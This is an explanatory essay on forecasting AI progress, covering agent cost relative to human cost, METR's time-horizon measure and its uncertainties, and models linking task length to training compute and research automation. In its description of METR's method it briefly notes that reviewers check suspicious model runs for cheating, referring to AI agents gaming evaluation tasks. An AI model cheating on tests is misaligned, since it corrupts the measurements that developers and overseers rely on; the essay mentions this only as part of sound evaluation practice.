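A rising cost per task can mean that agents are becoming less economical, or only that they are doing more work. Ryan Greenblatt separates the two in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He would reserve "inference scaling" for spending more relative to what a human would cost on the same task.

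Suppose a human engineer costs $120 an hour and an agent does one-hour tasks for $6 each, or 5% of the human cost. Its successor can do four-hour tasks, which would cost $480 with a human engineer. If the successor costs $24 per task, that is four times as much as before but still 5% of the human cost, and the developer could repeat that kind of improvement many times. If it costs $240 per task, that is half the human cost, and one more step like that would make the agent five times as expensive as a human.

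Greenblatt pictures this as a frontier on a chart with logarithmic axes, one for the budget for a task and the other for the length of task an agent can complete. The human line rises steadily, because twice the money buys a task twice as long. An agent's line runs roughly parallel at a lower cost for short tasks, then flattens as tasks approach the limit of its ability. He expects a better model to lower costs a little, but mainly to extend the straight part of the line to longer tasks. Along that part, longer tasks cost more, but the agent's cost stays the same fraction of the human cost.

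His curves are illustrative, and he labels the data as fake. He suspected that most progress in 2025 looked like this, with exceptions such as winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on learning to use much more inference relative to human cost.

METR's public data now allow a rough check. Pricing its token counts at the rates on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, puts the cost of successful runs near each model's time horizon at roughly 3% of the human cost. That share shows no upward trend across models, and capping spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slows the growth in time horizons. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, far below Ord's figures. The calculation has its own weaknesses, since the data don't separate input tokens from output tokens, which have different prices, and models may succeed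 mostly on tasks that are cheap for them. But the trend supports Greenblatt's view for software tasks with a clear pass or fail.

The agents look worse on open-ended research. In July 2026, METR measured what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a human produce the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI produces more improvement for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spent about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% speedup, a figure it calls very uncertain. Six AI models then worked alone with up to $10,000 each. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 of human effort on the whole project.

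GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Both started from the contest's 78th record, after people had found the easier improvements. METR didn't test newer models such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, the result fits the flat part of Greenblatt's frontier, where an agent with a large budget achieves much less per dollar than a person does.

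### Which cost to track

To predict when an ability will first appear, a forecaster should track the best result at any budget somebody would plausibly pay. A company might spend $1 million on a proof or a drug candidate, so a high price per attempt doesn't delay that date much. The price of older abilities is a poor guide to when a new one will appear, because the cost of reaching a score is finite only if the model can reach it at all (METR, 2026). McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly because they could do more tasks, and do them more reliably, not because they used fewer tokens.

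For wide use, a better measure is the cost per success relative to the cost of a human, at the reliability the job requires. An agent that costs 5% of the human price per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 10% of that price per success, if attempts are independent and failures are easy to spot. If a person has to check every attempt, the checking can easily cost more than the agent.

The gap between the two dates depends on the price at first appearance. Let R be that price divided by the human cost, and let f be the factor by which the price falls each year. The wait until the agent costs no more than a human is

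$$\text{wait in years} = \frac{\log R}{\log f}$$

An ability that arrives at ten times the human cost takes 1.4 years to reach parity if prices fall fivefold a year, and about 11 months if they fall 13-fold, Roodman's rate. Ord's prediction that the lag will keep growing holds only if R keeps rising. If R tripled every year while prices fell tenfold, each year's new abilities would take about six months longer to reach parity than the previous year's. If R stays at 3%, as on METR's software tasks, cost causes no delay.

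Cheaper inference doesn't guarantee wide access immediately, because a company can keep its best model to itself. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, so competitors usually limit how long a company can restrict access to that level of capability.

Capacity also limits how many agents can work at once. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, it would take more than two years to give every agent 30 times as many tokens, even if the number of agents stayed the same. OpenAI's researchers are increasing their use much faster. The value of their coding-agent usage has recently doubled about every month, which would be a 4,000-fold increase over a year.

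## Task length as the new headline measure

Compute, thinking time and price measure the inputs to an AI model's work. In public debate, METR's time horizon, a measure of output, has largely replaced them. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025, METR found that the time horizon had been doubling about every seven months, or half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. In November 2026, the reported doubling time was 3.6 months, or a full OOM a year.

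These rates happen to match Aschenbrenner's for physical compute and base effective compute, but the match alone isn't evidence of a link between task length and training compute. A task that takes a person ten times as long doesn't necessarily need a model with ten times the training compute, so establishing a link would require data on both.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works now:

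1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, try the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers finish in 32, 64 and 128 minutes, the task counts as 64 minutes long, and a fourth who fails doesn't change that.
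3. Each model tries every task six to eight times, working alone with a set of tools. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and each run counts as a pass or a fail.
4. METR fits an S-curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. Tasks from a large family of similar tasks get less weight.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

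The curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The steepness, β, determines how far below it the 80% horizon lies:

$$h_{80} = \frac{h}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

Here is a small example with invented results, in which a model makes eight attempts at each of five tasks:

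| Human time | Successes out of 8 | Success rate | Fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 minutes | 7 | 88% | 88% |
| 16 minutes | 6 | 75% | 73% |
| 64 minutes | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 2 | 25% | 27% |
| 1,024 minutes | 1 | 13% | 12% |

The best fit has β = 0.73 and h = 64 minutes, which is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 64 divided by 6.7, or just under 10 minutes.

Real models show gaps of this size too. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. Extending the curve to 99% gives about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, since the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other.

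A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people also often take it for how long a model can work without help. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one 1,000-hour task, because anyone could split them among 1,000 workers. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

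### From 50 minutes to a working week

The table gives METR's estimates for a few leading models. The estimates come from different versions of the task suite, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
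| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains, so METR needed longer ones. Its January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, raised the number of tasks estimated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But within weeks, Opus 4.6 was succeeding at so many of the long tasks that METR called the new suite nearly saturated.

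Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart and warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. By October, METR had added no more models to the chart, although labs kept releasing new ones.

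METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title ends "and are getting harder to measure". The update presents results for public models and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The 3.6-month doubling time and the estimate that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week both come from the news site The Information, and are reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

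To convert a doubling time of d months into OOMs a year, multiply the number of doublings in a year by the logarithm of 2:

$$\text{OOMs a year} = \frac{12}{d} \times \log_{10} 2 \approx \frac{3.6}{d}$$

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, supplies the separate rates for 2024 and 2025:

| Period or estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | OOMs a year |
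| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 0.5 |
| 2024 alone | 185 days | 3.9 times | 0.6 |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times | 0.8 |
| Rate before the November 2026 update | 4 months | 8 times | 0.9 |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 1.0 |

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) attributes the four-month rate to METR's original plot. That rate can only describe the later part of the plot, because the 2025 paper gave seven months for the whole period and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. The big change was therefore from seven months to four, and the November figure is only 10% shorter than the one before it.

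A rough check supports the faster rate. In the roughly 18 months between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra, the horizon rose from 50 minutes to 40 hours. That is 5.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. At the old rate of one every seven months, the best horizon in September 2026 would have been about five hours, which Opus 4.5 had already reached in November 2025.

### Why forecasters moved to it

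To measure task length, METR needs only a working copy of the model from the developer, whereas anyone counting compute has to guess at figures the labs keep secret.

The time horizon also avoids double counting because it measures the combined effect of pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL), longer thinking and better agent software.

Task length is also measured in a familiar unit. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) points out that models already outperformed experts on most exam-style problems for a fraction of the cost, and that people found even current abilities confusing. Most people have some idea of what a week's work involves, but few know what to expect from a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The main alternative is Epoch AI's ECI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that ECI can merge many benchmarks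 because its scores aren't tied to an outside unit, which also makes them harder to interpret.

All this made the chart unusually influential. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, described it as many people's introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal. Nguyen and Fithian say it helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

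### What a time horizon leaves out

A time horizon combines every source of improvement, so it can't show which one was responsible. Greenblatt, for example, had seen a reasonable case that a big increase in RL would bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. Labs did scale up RL a lot, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. RL may have done less than he thought possible, or it may have worked well while gains from other sources slowed, and METR's chart would look the same either way.

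To judge how long the trend can last, a forecaster needs to know what caused the faster doubling. If it was cheap RL, the doubling should slow as RL takes up more of the training budget. If it was better algorithms, there is no particular reason to expect a slowdown at that point. A count of compute at least lets a forecaster check whether labs can afford the next OOM.

METR drew an exponential because, for models released up to March 2025, it fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve also looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. That's a good reason not to predict a ceiling from this data, but it isn't evidence that there is none. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the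 exponential growth, though they stress that estimating a model's horizon doesn't involve its release date. The growth shows up when the horizons are plotted against time.

The horizon's growth rate also rose, from 0.5 OOMs a year until 2024 to 0.9 or 1.0 afterward, so no single exponential fits the whole period and anyone extending the line has to choose which rate to use. Over two years, a horizon of 40 hours grows to about 430 hours at the old rate and 4,000 hours at the new one. At 40 hours a week, the first is less than three months of work and the second is nearly two years.

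The horizon also doesn't measure how much a model costs to run. METR gives models a generous token budget and checks whether they had enough, so a model that needs ten times as many tokens as another can get the same horizon.

### Few long tasks, and many ways to fit a curve

The Opus 4.6 interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans a factor of 12, or 3.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that's more than a year of progress. In a review of its own analysis published in March 2026, METR traced much of the uncertainty to its set of tasks. Only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. The choice of tasks matters more than any statistical choice and often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

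METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate for those. It found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80% of individual timed attempts were within a factor of three. With errors this large, the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length somebody overestimated, so the horizons of the best models are probably too high.

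People who fail have no effect on a task's length, which creates an error in the other direction. A two-hour average from the one engineer in four who succeeded probably understates the difficulty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates how much this matters, in the last row below. The other rows are METR's own:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
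| --- | --- |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 12 to 7.2 hours for Opus 4.6; usually 5–10% for others |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 12 to 9 hours for Opus 4.6 |
| Use a different reasonable curve | up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for noise in human times | about 30% lower for the best models, possibly 0–60% |
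| Take failed human attempts into account | 28–47% higher |

The first row depends on very few tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four public machine-learning problems, and leaving out the public tasks removed that advantage. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. METR thinks the scores are legitimate because the model is generally strong at this kind of optimization problem, and it takes the result as a sign that a few tasks can matter a lot.

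The second row is stranger because better performance gives a shorter 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed at very easy tasks. Under the S-curve, success on such tasks is almost certain, so a few failures make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve falls more slowly at the other end, where few tasks constrain it, and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper, which cuts the 50% horizon by a quarter while nearly doubling the 80% horizon.

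METR found an outright mistake of a similar kind in its own work. Until 3 March 2026, its software penalized steep curves, which raised the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting this lowered recent results by up to 20%. METR generally replies to worries about fitting that reasonable alternatives usually stay inside its confidence intervals, which is true mainly because the intervals are so wide.

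The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the trend line moves up without getting steeper. Still, a change of nearly 10% is about the difference between four months and 3.6, so the November figure is weak evidence of any further acceleration.

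The people who attempt METR's harder tasks may be better engineers than those who attempt the easier ones. If they are, the long tasks would take an average engineer longer than METR assumes, and horizons have grown faster than the chart's slope shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

Nguyen and Fithian also argue that equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. They refitted the data for 26 models, letting difficulty rise with human time along any curve. For AI models, difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are one OOM. Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's. This result weakens any claim about how fast models improved while their horizons were between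 2 and 30 minutes. It can't explain the fast growth since early 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already past 30 minutes.

Lewis (2026) goes further, arguing in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. If so, METR's data can show exponential growth in task length but not in capability itself. The data could still support a forecast of when models will manage month-long software projects, but not a claim that the next tenfold increase will matter as much as the last one.

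### Judgment and real work

METR has always favored tasks that a program can score, which are the easiest to use for RL. The open-ended tasks in the November update test how far progress on them carries over, and the first results are poor. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

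METR had long warned against reading the headline figure too broadly. Its tasks come with complete instructions, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations and knowledge of a particular project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by someone who knows the code. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. METR found exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several OOMs. A model with a horizon of a working week on checkable software tasks could have a horizon of minutes on other work.

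In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam tried to measure that gap with data from inside OpenAI and Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on real work at the two companies with those expected from the models' benchmark scores. The expected horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam puts the expected 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply 80% horizons on real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

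Naam takes the long horizons in this comparison from an extrapolation that converts ECI scores into task lengths, not from METR's measurements. The 26.7 hours for GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon looks too long. If its 50% horizon is about 40 hours, its 80% horizon should be several times shorter. The 50% horizon was 5.5 times the 80% horizon for GPT-5 and roughly 10 times for Opus 4.6, and ratios in that range would put GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon between four and seven hours. That is still 20 to 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the smaller of Naam's two gaps for OpenAI seems about right.

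Some of what remains may come from the choice of 80%. Critics told Naam that some real tasks may be impossible, and even a small share of such tasks would shorten the 80% horizon proportionally more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of tasks of every length were impossible, the 50% horizon on GPT-5's curve would fall from 137 minutes to 88, and the 80% horizon would fall from 25 minutes to less than five. If 20% were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. METR's suite has fewer impossible tasks, because people have completed most of the tasks in it.

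Faisal reports that OpenAI acknowledges a gap on judgment-heavy work in its own data, and the result fits Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. So the gap is probably real. For forecasting, whether it stays constant matters more than its exact size. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would trail METR's by about 18 months, and a forecaster could simply add that delay to the predicted dates.

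Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, pushing the forecasts back by a fixed delay will not correct them. But four months is only about one doubling time at METR's rate. Employees may also have given the newer models messier work of the same length, which would hold down the measured horizon even as the models improved.

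## Linking task length back to compute

METR's trend in task length does not by itself show why the growth would continue or stop, but growth in compute depends on money, chips and power, so forecasters can estimate when labs could reach the next order of magnitude (OOM). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. To use this figure to forecast task length, forecasters have to work out how much task length increases with compute.

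### Ten times the compute, five times the task length

The simplest attempt is a forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*. Its author paired METR's 50% time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes. The slope was 0.694, so

$$h \propto C^{0.694}$$

where h is the time horizon and C is training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 10^0.694, or 4.9.

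If compute grows fourfold a year, it grows by 0.60 OOMs, and the horizon grows by 0.694 × 0.60 = 0.42 OOMs. A doubling is 0.30 OOMs, so the doubling time is

$$\frac{0.301}{0.694 \times 0.602} \approx 0.72 \text{ years, or } 8.6 \text{ months}$$

METR's observed rates are all faster:

| METR's trend | Doubling time | Growth in task length per year | Left over after the fit's 0.42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
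| 2019 to March 2025 | 7 months | 0.52 OOMs | 0.10 OOMs |
| Before the November 2026 update | 4 months | 0.90 OOMs | 0.48 OOMs |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 1.00 OOMs | 0.58 OOMs |

So the fit covers about 80% of the growth up to March 2025 but less than half of the recent growth.

### Compute and release date rise together

The leftover doesn't capture all algorithmic progress, because the slope of 0.694 already includes a lot of it. Newer models usually had both more compute and better algorithms, so a line fitted against compute alone counts the gains from both as gains from compute. The post's example is Qwen2 72B, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer time horizon.

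The fit isn't very tight either, with an R² of 0.73, and task length tracks release date better than it tracks compute. One commenter on the post attributed this to METR mostly testing frontier models. Frontier models released around the same time tend to have similar amounts of compute, so it is hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. Using only GPT models lowers the slope to 0.509 and improves the fit, but that leaves four data points, and each bigger GPT was also newer.

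A better test compares models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and they corrected for Meta having trained its small and large models on the same text, which made the ratio of text to parameters vary with size. The slope of log horizon against log compute was 0.454, so ten times the compute with unchanged algorithms makes the horizon only 2.8 times as long. This result comes from two families of fairly old models, but it's the best available estimate of the effect of compute alone.

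With that slope, algorithms can have their own term:

$$\text{growth in horizon} = 0.454 \times (\text{growth in compute} + \text{growth in efficiency})$$

with all growth in OOMs a year. A seven-month doubling time needs 0.52/0.454 = 1.14 OOMs of effective compute a year. Physical compute supplies 0.60, which leaves 0.54 for algorithms, a factor of about 3.4 a year. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5 from METR's data, close to other estimates for pretraining, though their 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37.

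By the same calculation, a doubling time of 3.6 months requires effective compute to grow by 2.2 OOMs a year, and algorithms would have to improve about 40-fold. That is four times Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold, and near the top of its 80% interval.

### What else could be speeding up task length

Reinforcement learning (RL) is an obvious candidate, and the timing fits. Labs scaled it up cheaply from a low base and aimed much of it at coding, which makes up most of METR's tests.

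Training compute totals exclude the compute that models use to think for longer. Redwood Research calls it an open question how much of recent progress came from spending more on inference. On METR's software tasks, probably little of it did, since capping inference spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slows the trend in task length.

AI may also be speeding up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's recent estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. They convert this to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). Multiplying the old horizon growth of 0.52 OOMs a year by 1.7 gives 0.88, which is most of the way to the new rate.

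That can't be the full explanation, because horizons were already growing faster in 2024 and early 2025. METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR's figure for Anthropic is also imprecise, since METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

Whatever the mix, the original fit does badly on newer models. In the post, 10³¹ FLOP corresponds to tasks of about 2.5 months of calendar time, or roughly 1,800 hours. At 10²⁶ FLOP, five OOMs lower, the fit gives a task length about 3,000 times shorter, or 37 minutes. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. If Opus 4.6 was one of those models, its horizon is about 20 times what the fit gives, and even the bottom of METR's interval, 5.3 hours, is more than eight times the fit's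 value.

If better methods can lengthen the tasks a model can complete 20-fold at the same compute, the line can't set a minimum amount of compute for any task length. This undercuts the post's most pessimistic calculation. The post extends the line to tasks that would take a person 100 years, gets about 10³⁵ FLOP, and concludes that training superintelligence would be impossible without a breakthrough in software or hardware.

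### Putting reasoning models on the chart

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* couldn't include o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Epoch AI had no estimates of their training compute. One commenter on the post tried to fill the gap by having o3 guess the "effective training compute" of each OpenAI model. The resulting chart put one-month tasks about 3.5 OOMs beyond o3, or about three and a half years away at a tenfold increase a year.

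The commenter was right to add the caveat that "this doesn't really make sense!" OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures, so o3 had little evidence for its guesses except how good each model is. If it guessed higher compute for the better models, a chart of ability against those guesses will show a neat line whatever the real compute was.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* measures improvement in standard deviations of human performance instead of task length. It estimates about one standard deviation per OOM of effective compute, with big error bars. Scores on AIME and on the programming site Codeforces rose by about one standard deviation from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI's statement that o3 used ten times o1's compute seems to confirm the rate. But if Epoch AI is right that the tenfold increase was in RL alone, total training compute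 grew by much less than an OOM, and the match is partly luck.

Low chip utilization during RL also distorts a count in FLOP. Another commenter on the forum post estimated that a large model would use about 12% of the chips' peak speed while generating its attempts, compared with around 40% in pretraining. At those rates, if generation took half the chip time of a training run, it would account for only 23% of the FLOP. The slope of task length against FLOP should therefore change as RL grows, and data from before 2025 are of little use for estimating the new slope.

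### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues studied how time horizons would change if labs couldn't keep expanding their compute. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. A slowdown in compute growth would therefore slow both the growth of final training runs and the improvement of algorithms.

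The paper adds that horizons and research compute had both grown at steady rates since about 2019. Together with the model, this implies that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so if compute grows half as fast, horizons do too.

For future compute they used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI then reaches one-month tasks at 50% reliability four years later than on the simple trend, and at 80% reliability seven years later. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they require comes after the slowdown. For example, if horizons grow by one OOM a year for two years and then by half an OOM a year, a milestone two OOMs away isn't delayed, one three OOMs away comes a year late, and one four OOMs away comes two years late.

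The delays also depend on the slope staying at 0.454. The slope seemed to flatten a little at the top of the Llama and Qwen data. When the researchers allowed for that, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

The proportionality has already failed in the other direction. The growth rate of horizons has roughly doubled since 2024, with no sign that the growth rate of compute has. The weak point is probably the assumption that only compute limits algorithmic progress. When the paper adds human researchers as a second limit, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the number of human researchers grows slowly. AI systems that do research could increase labor much faster, and the paper explicitly rules out self-reinforcing progress without more compute.

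### Adding research labor

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes that feedback. It works roughly like this:

1. Convert METR's trend from calendar time to effective compute, then extend it to the horizon at which AI could do all of a lab's coding. This gives the effective compute that full coding automation requires.
2. Let the share of coding tasks that AI can do rise along an S-curve as effective compute approaches that level.
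3. Combine human and AI coding labor with compute for experiments. Neither can fully replace the other, so a lab with unlimited coders still has to wait for its experiments.
4. Multiply by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, which AI also acquires as it improves.
5. The result raises software efficiency, with each improvement harder to find than the last. Efficiency times training compute gives the new effective compute, and the loop starts again.

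Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, has put the horizon required in step 1 at around 125 years of human work, so METR's trend has to be extrapolated about four OOMs past a working week. Over that distance, the result depends heavily on whether each doubling takes the same amount of effective compute as the one before. The AI Futures Project thinks doublings should get easier, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

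A simplified calculation shows the effect. At a slope of 0.454, one doubling takes 0.66 OOMs of effective compute. Thirteen doublings would take a 40-hour horizon to about 160 years of full-time work:

| Each doubling takes | Effective compute needed | Time at 1.15 OOMs a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% less than the last | 4.9 OOMs | 4.3 years |
| The same as the last | 8.6 OOMs | 7.5 years |
| 10% more than the last | 16.3 OOMs | 14.2 years |

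METR's data is too noisy to measure a 10% difference like this. Yet this parameter alone can move the date of full coding automation by two decades in the full model, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

That sensitivity is a main reason Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, built the simpler model. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33, and uses software efficiency and compute directly, without time horizon. In the model, as of January 2026, software efficiency grows fivefold a year, compute grows 2.6-fold a year, and AI can already do 25% to 50% of AI research and development work. The number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029.

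People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, twice as many people can work on each remaining one, and if it does 99%, 100 times as many can. Research speeds up by much less than that, because extra labor has steeply diminishing returns. Over METR's range for those returns, 100 times as much labor makes research 1.6 to 5 times as fast.

The link from compute to automation is an S-curve, and its steepness is mostly a guess. Going from 50% to 73% of tasks takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, going from 50% to 99% takes between 3.0 and 8.4 OOMs. At the starting growth rate of 5 × 2.6 = 13 times a year, that would take 2.7 to 7.5 years, before counting any speedup from automation. The result depends most on this steepness and on how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and much less on the other parameters.

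Most of Kwa's simulations reach a 1,000- to 10-million-fold gain in software efficiency and 300 to 3,000 times the research output by 2035. Kwa made some deliberately cautious choices, such as never letting AI do 100% of the work. But the parameters are educated guesses, the project took about 15 hours, and Kwa doubts that anyone can test the model on the past, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. Dropping time horizon also still leaves a hard conversion. Forecasters have to estimate how much compute it takes to automate another quarter of the work, instead of how much a 125-year task needs, though the new question at least concerns something labs can start to measure.

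New measurements can change these models a lot. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulations that reached 1.7. This is a quick way to update, but the remaining simulations are unusual, and filtering won't fix the model if its structure is wrong.

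### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives forecasters another measure of ability to set against compute. It merges 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and many models have taken only some of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it puts them on one scale. Each model gets a capability C, each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

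$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A statistical program finds the values that best match all the scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult on this scale, but going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI then fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other ECI score is relative to those two.

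The ECI calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so any relation between ECI and compute has to come from the benchmark results.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a similar change, from about 8 points a year to 15, but dated it to April 2024, several months before o1. Individual scores are uncertain by a few points. For example, Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6, with a 90% interval from 158.9 to 164.7. The width of that interval equals about five months of progress at 14 points a year.

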